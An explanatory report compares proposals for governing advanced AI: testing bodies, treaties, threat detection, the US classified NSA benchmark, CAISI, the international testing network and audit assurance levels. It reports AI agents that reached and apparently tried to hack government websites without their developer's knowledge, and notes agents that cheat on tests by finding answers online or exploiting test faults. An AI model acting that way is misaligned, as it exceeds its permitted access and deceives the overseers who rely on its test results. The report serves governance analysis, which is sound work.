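# International governance of advanced AI for security: evaluation bodies, treaties and threat detection compared

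## Three functions proposed for governing advanced AI: testing, agreements and detection

International security governance of advanced AI is the attempt by states, companies and outside experts to stop the most capable AI systems from helping attackers, escaping human control or setting states against each other. Most of it is new, and much of it has only been proposed. The proposals differ a lot in detail, but three functions keep coming up: testing AI models, making agreements between states, and detecting unannounced threats.

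Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, proposed the three functions together in a talk at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. NTI's announcement dates the talk to January 24, and its series page, *FutureSafe Innovation Forum*, lists it under 2024. In the fullest account, by Jaworek, who directs NTI's nuclear policy program, Schmidt envisions a structure with AI evaluation companies, agreements and treaties, and AI-powered threat detection and response.

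Schmidt seems to have said least about the evaluation companies. Jaworek's account mentions them without describing them, but it includes a reason for wanting them: developers have a limited understanding of what their systems know, and the systems pick up skills nobody set out to teach. A week after the talk, Schmidt wrote in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *How we can control AI* (2024), that many large language models (the programs behind chatbots) cost more than $100 million to develop and need months of testing and refinement. A company spending that much is at least easy to find. But at NTI Schmidt also worried about open-source models, which anyone can download, and expected harm to come "from some corner that we are not expecting". Testing companies have no obvious way to find harm from such unexpected sources.

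Schmidt suggested that agreements start with a "no-surprise" treaty, under which states would not run secret tests, which a rival might notice and react to. This is close to a confidence-building measure in arms control, a voluntary step, such as notification or data exchange, that reduces suspicion without proving compliance.

Detection got the most detail. Schmidt worried that someone could set an AI system without guardrails to look for weaknesses in a target and keep attacking until it got in. Spotting the pattern of such attacks would take AI-enabled defences, and Schmidt thought a way to disconnect from the internet entirely would also be necessary. The same talk included a warning that malicious users could use open-source models to synthesise deadly pathogens, but Jaworek records no equivalent proposal for detecting that.

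This sketch leaves open who would pay the evaluators, which states would sign first and who would run the detection systems. Schmidt said humanity would have to build a "human trust framework", which would be "extremely difficult". The starting points named in the talk were President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. President Trump revoked the executive order a year later. The idea of evaluation as an industry has lasted better. An August article in Fortune (2026) backed a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would create a market for verification outside the AI labs.

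### Why states treat advanced AI as a security matter

The models at issue are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models of January 2024 are now far behind the frontier.

In their proposal for a treaty on superintelligence, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a fairly standard list of dangers: misuse by malicious actors, AI systems whose aims diverge from what people want, and geopolitical instability. Governments list similar dangers and usually call the second "loss of control". The specific fear about geopolitical instability is strategic surprise, in which a rival gains a decisive capability without warning.

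AI can be misused because it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. A model that finds a software flaw can help the owner fix it and an intruder exploit it. Biology has the same problem. Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, an interview with a former US homeland security adviser, raises the concern that people could design biological weapons with "a laptop and an AI account". Sherwood-Randall's recommendations include a nationwide early warning system and rapid attribution, which means quickly working out who was responsible for an attack.

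Governments and AI companies have also made formal commitments on misuse. On November 9, 2026, the leaders of six countries and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyber operations and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The declaration is evidence that governments and developers are worried about misuse, but it doesn't document an attack.

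An actual incident of loss of control became public on September 25, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, along with Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no changes to its systems. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, placed the events in the summer and described the access as unauthorized. The damage appears to have been close to nil, but security officials should be concerned that the developer found out afterwards.

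Strategic surprise is harder to illustrate, since a successful secret program stays out of the news. Fear of such a program does some harm by itself. In a conversation about AI treaties published by the Center for Humane Technology, one speaker argued that paranoia about American hacking ability is enough to sustain pressure to build more capable systems. The same speaker expected states to promise restraint and then carry on in "an underground bunker military base". Schmidt has also turned towards this problem, in a paper written with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. According to Fortune (2025), *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that running AI development like the Manhattan Project could backfire, and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead.

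The best example from 2026 involves an ally. On June 12, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, and that Europe had no say in it and no route of appeal. The example is imperfect because nobody had hidden a capability, but it showed European governments that a decision in Washington could suddenly cut off their access to a frontier model.

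Countries can agree that AI is a security matter and still disagree on what to do about it. In September 2026, the leaders of some twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China had signed by September 22, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

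The next day the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and promoted open-source models. Neither of the two states with the most advanced AI industries was therefore backing the new institution, at least in the form proposed.

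### One incident, three functions

The OpenAI disclosure also helps show how testing, agreements and detection differ, because each would have addressed a different aspect of the same events.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find flaws in software. Testing starts when the owner hands over a model, and the evaluators see only that model, under conditions they set, for as long as they have it. In this case they might well have been too late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review concerned its agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation", so some of the behaviour probably occurred before there was a finished model to give to anyone outside.

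An audit would have had a better chance. It is an outside check of a company's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information. Auditors with access to OpenAI's internal logs could have asked how the company restricted its agents' internet access and whether the restrictions held. They would still have needed OpenAI's permission or a legal right of access.

A treaty binds states. The United States and China could, for instance, agree to make their companies report incidents of this kind to each other's governments. That would create a duty to report but would not by itself reveal any incident, and either government might suspect the other of withholding reports. Such an agreement therefore needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed treaty because the parties don't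 trust each other.

Threat detection means finding signs of an attack, a weapons programme or a dangerous weakness early enough to respond. It does not require anyone to declare or hand over anything. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, came across data on the open web about the OpenAI agents' activities during an independent investigation. Huamani and Burke report that the lab also found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack of a Department of Education website, without success. It found further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York.

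However, Transluce described some of this activity as "not clearly attributable" to OpenAI, which said that it was reviewing the report. Unlike an evaluator who has been given a model to test, someone reading traces on the web has to work out whose model left them. A state considering retaliation would want a firmer answer than Transluce could give.

Gaps like these are the usual argument for combining the functions. In layered governance, several institutions have different tasks, so one may catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the institutions miss different problems. Three bodies that all depend on what OpenAI chooses to tell them, for example, would catch little more than one would.

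### Why the models come from arms control

People who design AI agreements tend to start from earlier attempts by rival states to control dangerous technology. At the Security Council meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the present moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community must regulate AI as it had the atom. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026) raises the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI a few years from now.

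Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses safeguards (declarations, accounting and inspections) to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectorate to check that its members comply. AI proposals borrow from both treaties, and an important difference among them is whether they include a way to check compliance.

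The nuclear precedent also appeals because nuclear material is physical and inspectors can count it. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the computing power used to train or run models. Specialists measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier to find than an algorithm. However, a count of operations measures only how much computation went into a model, so inspectors would need other methods to learn how the model behaves.

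No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, takes as a sign that the world can build guardrails around dangerous technology. The record is some evidence for this, but treaties were only one part of the system that produced it. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists the American nuclear umbrella, NATO, intelligence and early-warning systems, US–Soviet arms-control treaties with their verification mechanisms, and export controls on missile technology, and describes this order as gradually crumbling. The absence of nuclear war alone can't establish how much of the credit belongs to inspections and how much to fear of retaliation.

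Schmidt was not confident that deterrence would carry over either. Jaworek reports that he told the NTI audience "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward" and called mutually assured destruction "untested" in the age of AI.

### Four questions for any arrangement

Fauchet, who favours a global agreement, lists the practical problems: what exactly the limits are, how anyone would measure and enforce them, and whether companies, governments or an independent body should monitor compliance. These problems can be reduced to four questions that apply equally to a testing body, a treaty or a detection system: what the people running it can observe, who grants them access, who can act on what they find, and how fast.

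Observation comes first because the rest depends on it. Evaluators watch a model's behaviour, auditors read a company's records, inspectors could count chips, and Transluce had traces on public websites. None of these fully replaces another. For example, an inspector could count every chip in a data centre without learning whether the model trained there can help someone make a pathogen.

Access can come from a company's goodwill, a legal duty or a treaty, while information on the open web needs no permission. Relying on goodwill lets developers pick their own safety auditors, which AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues creates a conflict of interest. The leaders behind the September call wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks", but did not say who would decide what is sufficient.

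The power to act often lies with a different body. Transluce could do little more than notify OpenAI and publish. The US government, by contrast, made one export-control decision in June, and users lost access to two frontier models. The institution the September signatories envisioned would "convene states" when a model crossed a capability threshold, but would leave the decision to them.

The older models look weakest on speed. OpenAI's agents visited the government sites in the summer, and the public heard about it in late September. That delay is tolerable when an agent is reading public data, but a warning that late would be useless if an agent had found a way into a power grid. Schmidt warned at NTI that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk", and the point applies to rule-making as well as to weapons. Fauchet expects any standard agreed today to need revisiting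 within a year or two, so by that estimate a treaty that took three years to negotiate would be out of date before it came into force.

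## Government evaluators: the classified US process and the international testing network

A government that wants to test a frontier model before its public release usually has to ask the developer for access. The United States and the United Kingdom both have bodies that do such testing, and both belong to a ten-member international network that compares testing methods. In 2026 the US government chose the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead its most sensitive tests, which measure models' hacking ability. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems. Its test and most of the rules around it are secret.

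The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Commerce Department already had a testing centre, but by May the department and the spy agencies disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). On June 2 President Trump settled much of the argument in the NSA's favour by signing Executive Order 14409.

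### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The third section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the testing rules. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test and a voluntary arrangement for using it.

The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring different models in the same way. For cyber capabilities, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, jointly build the benchmark and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the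 Pentagon. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".

The public text contains no score, no sample task and no fuller definition. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One colleague, Theo Bearman, wanted the designation to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research.

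The voluntary arrangement works in three steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government also choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers had anything as good. (A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

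In the official text, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, and public release may come later. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

Thirty days is a short time for this work. Bearman pointed out that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. The government also wants to use the model for defence during that month, so its testers may have to share their access with colleagues patching systems. Bearman asked for the framework to include clear expectations about what developers do with the findings, but the order contains none. If a tester finds that a model can break into a water company's control system, the order lets the government tell the developer, but the developer can still release the model.

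The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This was partly a policy choice, since the administration has promised not to burden the industry. An article in Just Security argues that there was also a legal obstacle, because the administration needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system, and the order invokes no such statute.

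The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also warns that the scheme would put sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems, making those systems a more attractive target.

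### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see the framework. The official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

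The next day, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on these meetings who spoke to reporters anonymously, so it could be wrong in places or out of date.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a version in which a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The sources said that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, which should bring in more kinds of expertise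 but also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

The closed-source condition is a big restriction that does not appear in the order. It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them, so testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. Yet the framework reportedly states explicitly that it does not restrict open models after release.

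The administration may not have decided whether to include open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry they were considering it. On the day of the briefing, however, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called at a security conference for the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). A government that wants American open models to spread has a reason not to slow them down, but leaving them out gives it less information about whether they are safe to spread.

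Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes some sense, because an early version may behave differently from the finished product. But companies use their best models internally first, sometimes for months, and never release some models. Joe O'Brien, in the collection from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted the NSA to explicitly consider these internal models. Testing a nearly finished model would probably also have come too late for the OpenAI agents that ended up on government websites.

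The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to US allies. When Axios tried to find out whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

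It is also unclear which companies have joined. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not name the participating companies. Without a list of participants or published results, outsiders cannot tell how many models the NSA has tested under the order, or whether any test changed a release.

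### How voluntary the process is

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that only half of the process is voluntary. He argued that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the label, which the NSA assigns "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Koopman is right about the text, but the practical effect depends on whether the model has been released. The NSA can score a product already on sale because it can buy access. It is much less clear how the agency would score an unreleased model whose developer refused to cooperate, and the order specifies no method. The order also attaches no legal duty to the label, so a company could in principle receive it and carry on as before.

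A stronger argument for calling the US system licensing rests on what the government did outside the order. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Department export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for selected partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice, because every developer must have known what had happened to Anthropic.

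The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration. Conner wrote both its article and the October piece, so the two are not independent sources. The dates are undisputed, though, and OpenAI's own statement supports the central claim that a request from this government is hard to refuse. The episode can't show how the framework operates, because the framework did not exist yet. OpenAI was responding to an informal request from a government that could also use a separate legal power.

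The informal power matters most for acting on a test result. The NSA can label a model, but the Commerce Department has shown that it can get one taken off the market. The administration can also act fast. GPT-5.6 went from restricted preview to reported clearance in twelve days. But such decisions have no published criteria and no obvious route of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

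### What happened to CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing centre began before the order, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

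It now has a third name, the one used in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change presumably follows from a presidential directive of September 29, which, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026), told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

The centre has always depended on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. Axios reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed too (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements let government testers examine models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Testers want these because a model that refuses to write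 an exploit may still be able to write one, and an attacker who gets around the refusals will have that ability.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* describes all of these as "pre-deployment", which seems inconsistent with CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it tested after they were available for anyone to download. The public has seen only part of this work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

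In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

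The Journal relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman told the paper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the story. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the reports and asked them to let the centre publish where possible. His letter cites the Journal and adds no new evidence (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

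If there was a pause, it was not complete. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16 and August 14, so both assessments must have come after the reported instruction. Perhaps officials lifted the pause, or perhaps it only ever applied to American companies' models. The second possibility would fit the interests involved. A report on a Chinese model's weaknesses discourages American businesses from using a competitor's product, which Budd mentions in the letter as a benefit of CAISI's work. A report on an American model's weaknesses might help someone attack it and would embarrass its developer.

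The centre still has the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This partly fills the gap that the order leaves outside cyber. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. However, a worrying result in chemistry does not lead to a label or a 30-day review, as one in hacking can.

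### The international network

In November 2024 the US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

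The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The network's name change was probably a retreat to some extent, given the US administration's dislike of the word. The new name also fairly describes what the members do together, which is compare ways of testing models. The network has no inspectors and can't make a company hand anything over, and national governments still make any decisions about models.

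In 2025, for example, Singapore's institute led a joint exercise with participants from Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and other members to test whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The test set contained more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Another AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

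The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated judge varied in how reliably it matched the human reviewers. The judge's inconsistency is a problem for the whole field, because testers use AI judges when there are too many answers for people to read. If the judge is worse in Telugu than in English, a score in Telugu may reflect the judge's mistakes as much as the model's behaviour. The participants concluded that such tests need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the automated judge and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

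An exercise like this benefits from many members, since no single institute is likely to have native speakers of all ten languages. Its materials, two downloadable models and a set of harmful requests, are also safe enough to share among ten governments. The NSA faces a different problem, because a working test of whether a model can break into a bank is not safe to share that widely.

The network has also published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement. NIST's own publications show that some of the field's open problems are still basic. In one, NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse results. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a gap of a few points between two AI models is real or due to the choice of test questions. Another covers cheating by AI agents, which can find an answer online or exploit a fault in the test software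 instead of doing the task. NIST is also accepting comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Uplift is close to what a security official wants to know about a biological or chemical risk.

The UK's role as coordinator rests on its own testing record. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like CAISI, the institute relies mainly on developers' goodwill for access to models. The two have worked together on a test of a model before its release and, more recently, on a joint exercise, according to NIST. The institute also seems to give other parts of the British state access to frontier models. In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026),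 a report on the NSA's use of the model.

That arrangement relied on Anthropic being willing and on Washington not objecting. The export controls in June showed that Washington might object, at least for ordinary users. If the unpublished framework limits which foreign governments can see a covered model before release, the network's coordinator could have to wait until the most capable American models are released to test them.

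The US position in the network is also a little odd, because CAISI's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Other members may reasonably wonder whether the Americans favour a testing method because it is the most accurate or because it suits American companies.

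China's absence is a bigger limitation, but members can still test many leading Chinese models because these are open-weight and anyone can download them without asking. Members can't examine models that Chinese companies have not released, and China has had no part in designing the tests. Any exchange between the US and China on testing methods has to happen outside the network.

### Secrecy, and who could check the results

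There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Realistic tasks contain realistic attack techniques, and criminals could use a public ranking to choose which model to misuse or steal. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which raises the score without showing any general ability. If the threshold were public, a company that wanted to avoid the label could tune its model to score just below it.

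These reasons apply to the questions and perhaps to the threshold. They apply much less to the rules about who may become a trusted partner, how long logs are kept or whether an ally may see a model, but the administration has kept those private too. Smaller AI companies have complained that they don't know the rules. A company can't plan a release around a 30-day review if it doesn't know whether its next model is likely to be covered.

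Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Suppose the NSA's benchmark underrates models that work slowly, because the testers stop each attempt after an hour. An academic could notice this within days if the method were published, but if it is classified, the error could last until such a model did some damage. Foreign governments would also have to trust the NSA's assessments of the best hacking tools, even though the agency would be getting early access to those tools and its work includes breaking into foreign networks. Close allies might accept that, but China would have no reason to.

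In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. As a partial remedy, Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These centres, usually run by universities or nonprofits, do long-term research for a government sponsor. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

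The proposal has practical advantages. The centres already have secure buildings, suitable technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would help with the smaller companies' complaint without revealing any test questions. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The added time is the more serious problem, because a second assessment would have to fit into a window that Bearman already considers tight.

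The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the assessors of the NSA's work. An assessor in that position would probably still catch technical errors, but it may be slower to conclude that the whole benchmark measures the wrong thing. Bearman instead proposes access standards that would let qualified third parties run their own evaluations, which would also spread the workload.

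Neither idea helps foreign governments much. British or Japanese officials would still have to rely on Americans with security clearances to confirm the findings of their cleared colleagues. A government could keep its tasks secret and still publish its methods, its error rates and the results for models already on sale. CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that at least some of this can be published. Allies could go further by running their own secret tests on the same model and comparing conclusions. They would need access to the model, and the White House has not released the framework for deciding who gets it.

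## Private evaluators and auditors of AI companies

Nonprofits and consulting firms, like governments, test frontier models, usually at the developer's invitation. The best known is probably METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own. Others specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks.

In September 2026, outside checks became close to official US policy. Six companies signed a four-point plan that included independent audits after a roundtable with President Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plan had no dates until the White House published deadlines on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have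 minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Evaluators usually access a model through an API, which lets their software send the model prompts and collect its answers. They run private sets of tasks and try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They then report their findings to the developer, and sometimes to the public.

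A company can pass such a test and still have a serious safety problem. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator testing the public product in those eleven months would presumably have found the filters working. To discover the gap, someone needed to know how Anthropic used its models internally. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, in a report on its risks.

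*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. It defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". To verify a claim, an auditor might check whether a company tested a model before release, as it said it did. The evaluation against standards also lets the auditor criticise a company for leaving out a test that it never claimed to run.

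The proposed audits would cover a broad range of risks, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine models that a company uses only internally, which the NSA's process may miss. But Brundage and colleagues mostly leave out open-weight models, because auditors can download them and so do not have the same problem getting access.

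Much of their argument is about a mistake they call abstraction error, which means examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. An evaluator makes this mistake by testing only a model and declaring the product safe, if the product also includes tools. An evaluator also makes it by examining every product and declaring the company safe, if the company runs a more capable model internally.

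### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors have to take less on trust. The dates below are estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

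| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditors still assume | Cost | When feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the system's internals; samples of logs, compute records, safety documents and staff interviews | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
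| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and short-notice inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

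An AAL-1 audit might conclude that in three weeks of API testing, the auditors found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is useful, but a more skilled team might have found such evidence in three months. The paper acknowledges that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit. It still recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

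At AAL-2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check the results. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using, and ask staff whether people follow the written release procedure. Such an audit should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, and would have had a reasonable chance of catching Anthropic's missing filters. It would probably not catch a secret training run or a well-organised fraud.

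The authors want AAL-2 as a near-term goal only for the companies closest to the state of the art, for example those that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the best at the time. This is a compromise, because they expect that some systems will eventually deserve the highest levels, but in January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Money is probably not the main obstacle to AAL-2, since a million dollars is about one per cent of what Schmidt said in 2024 it cost to develop many large models. Companies have more reason to worry about showing outsiders their logs and training data.

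At AAL-4, unlike at the other levels, auditors would assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying hard to cheat. The paper calls the results "treaty-grade", intended for uses such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Chips would have to produce cryptographic evidence of what they are and what they have run. Auditors would destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, several independent teams would check the same claims, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for revealing hidden compute.

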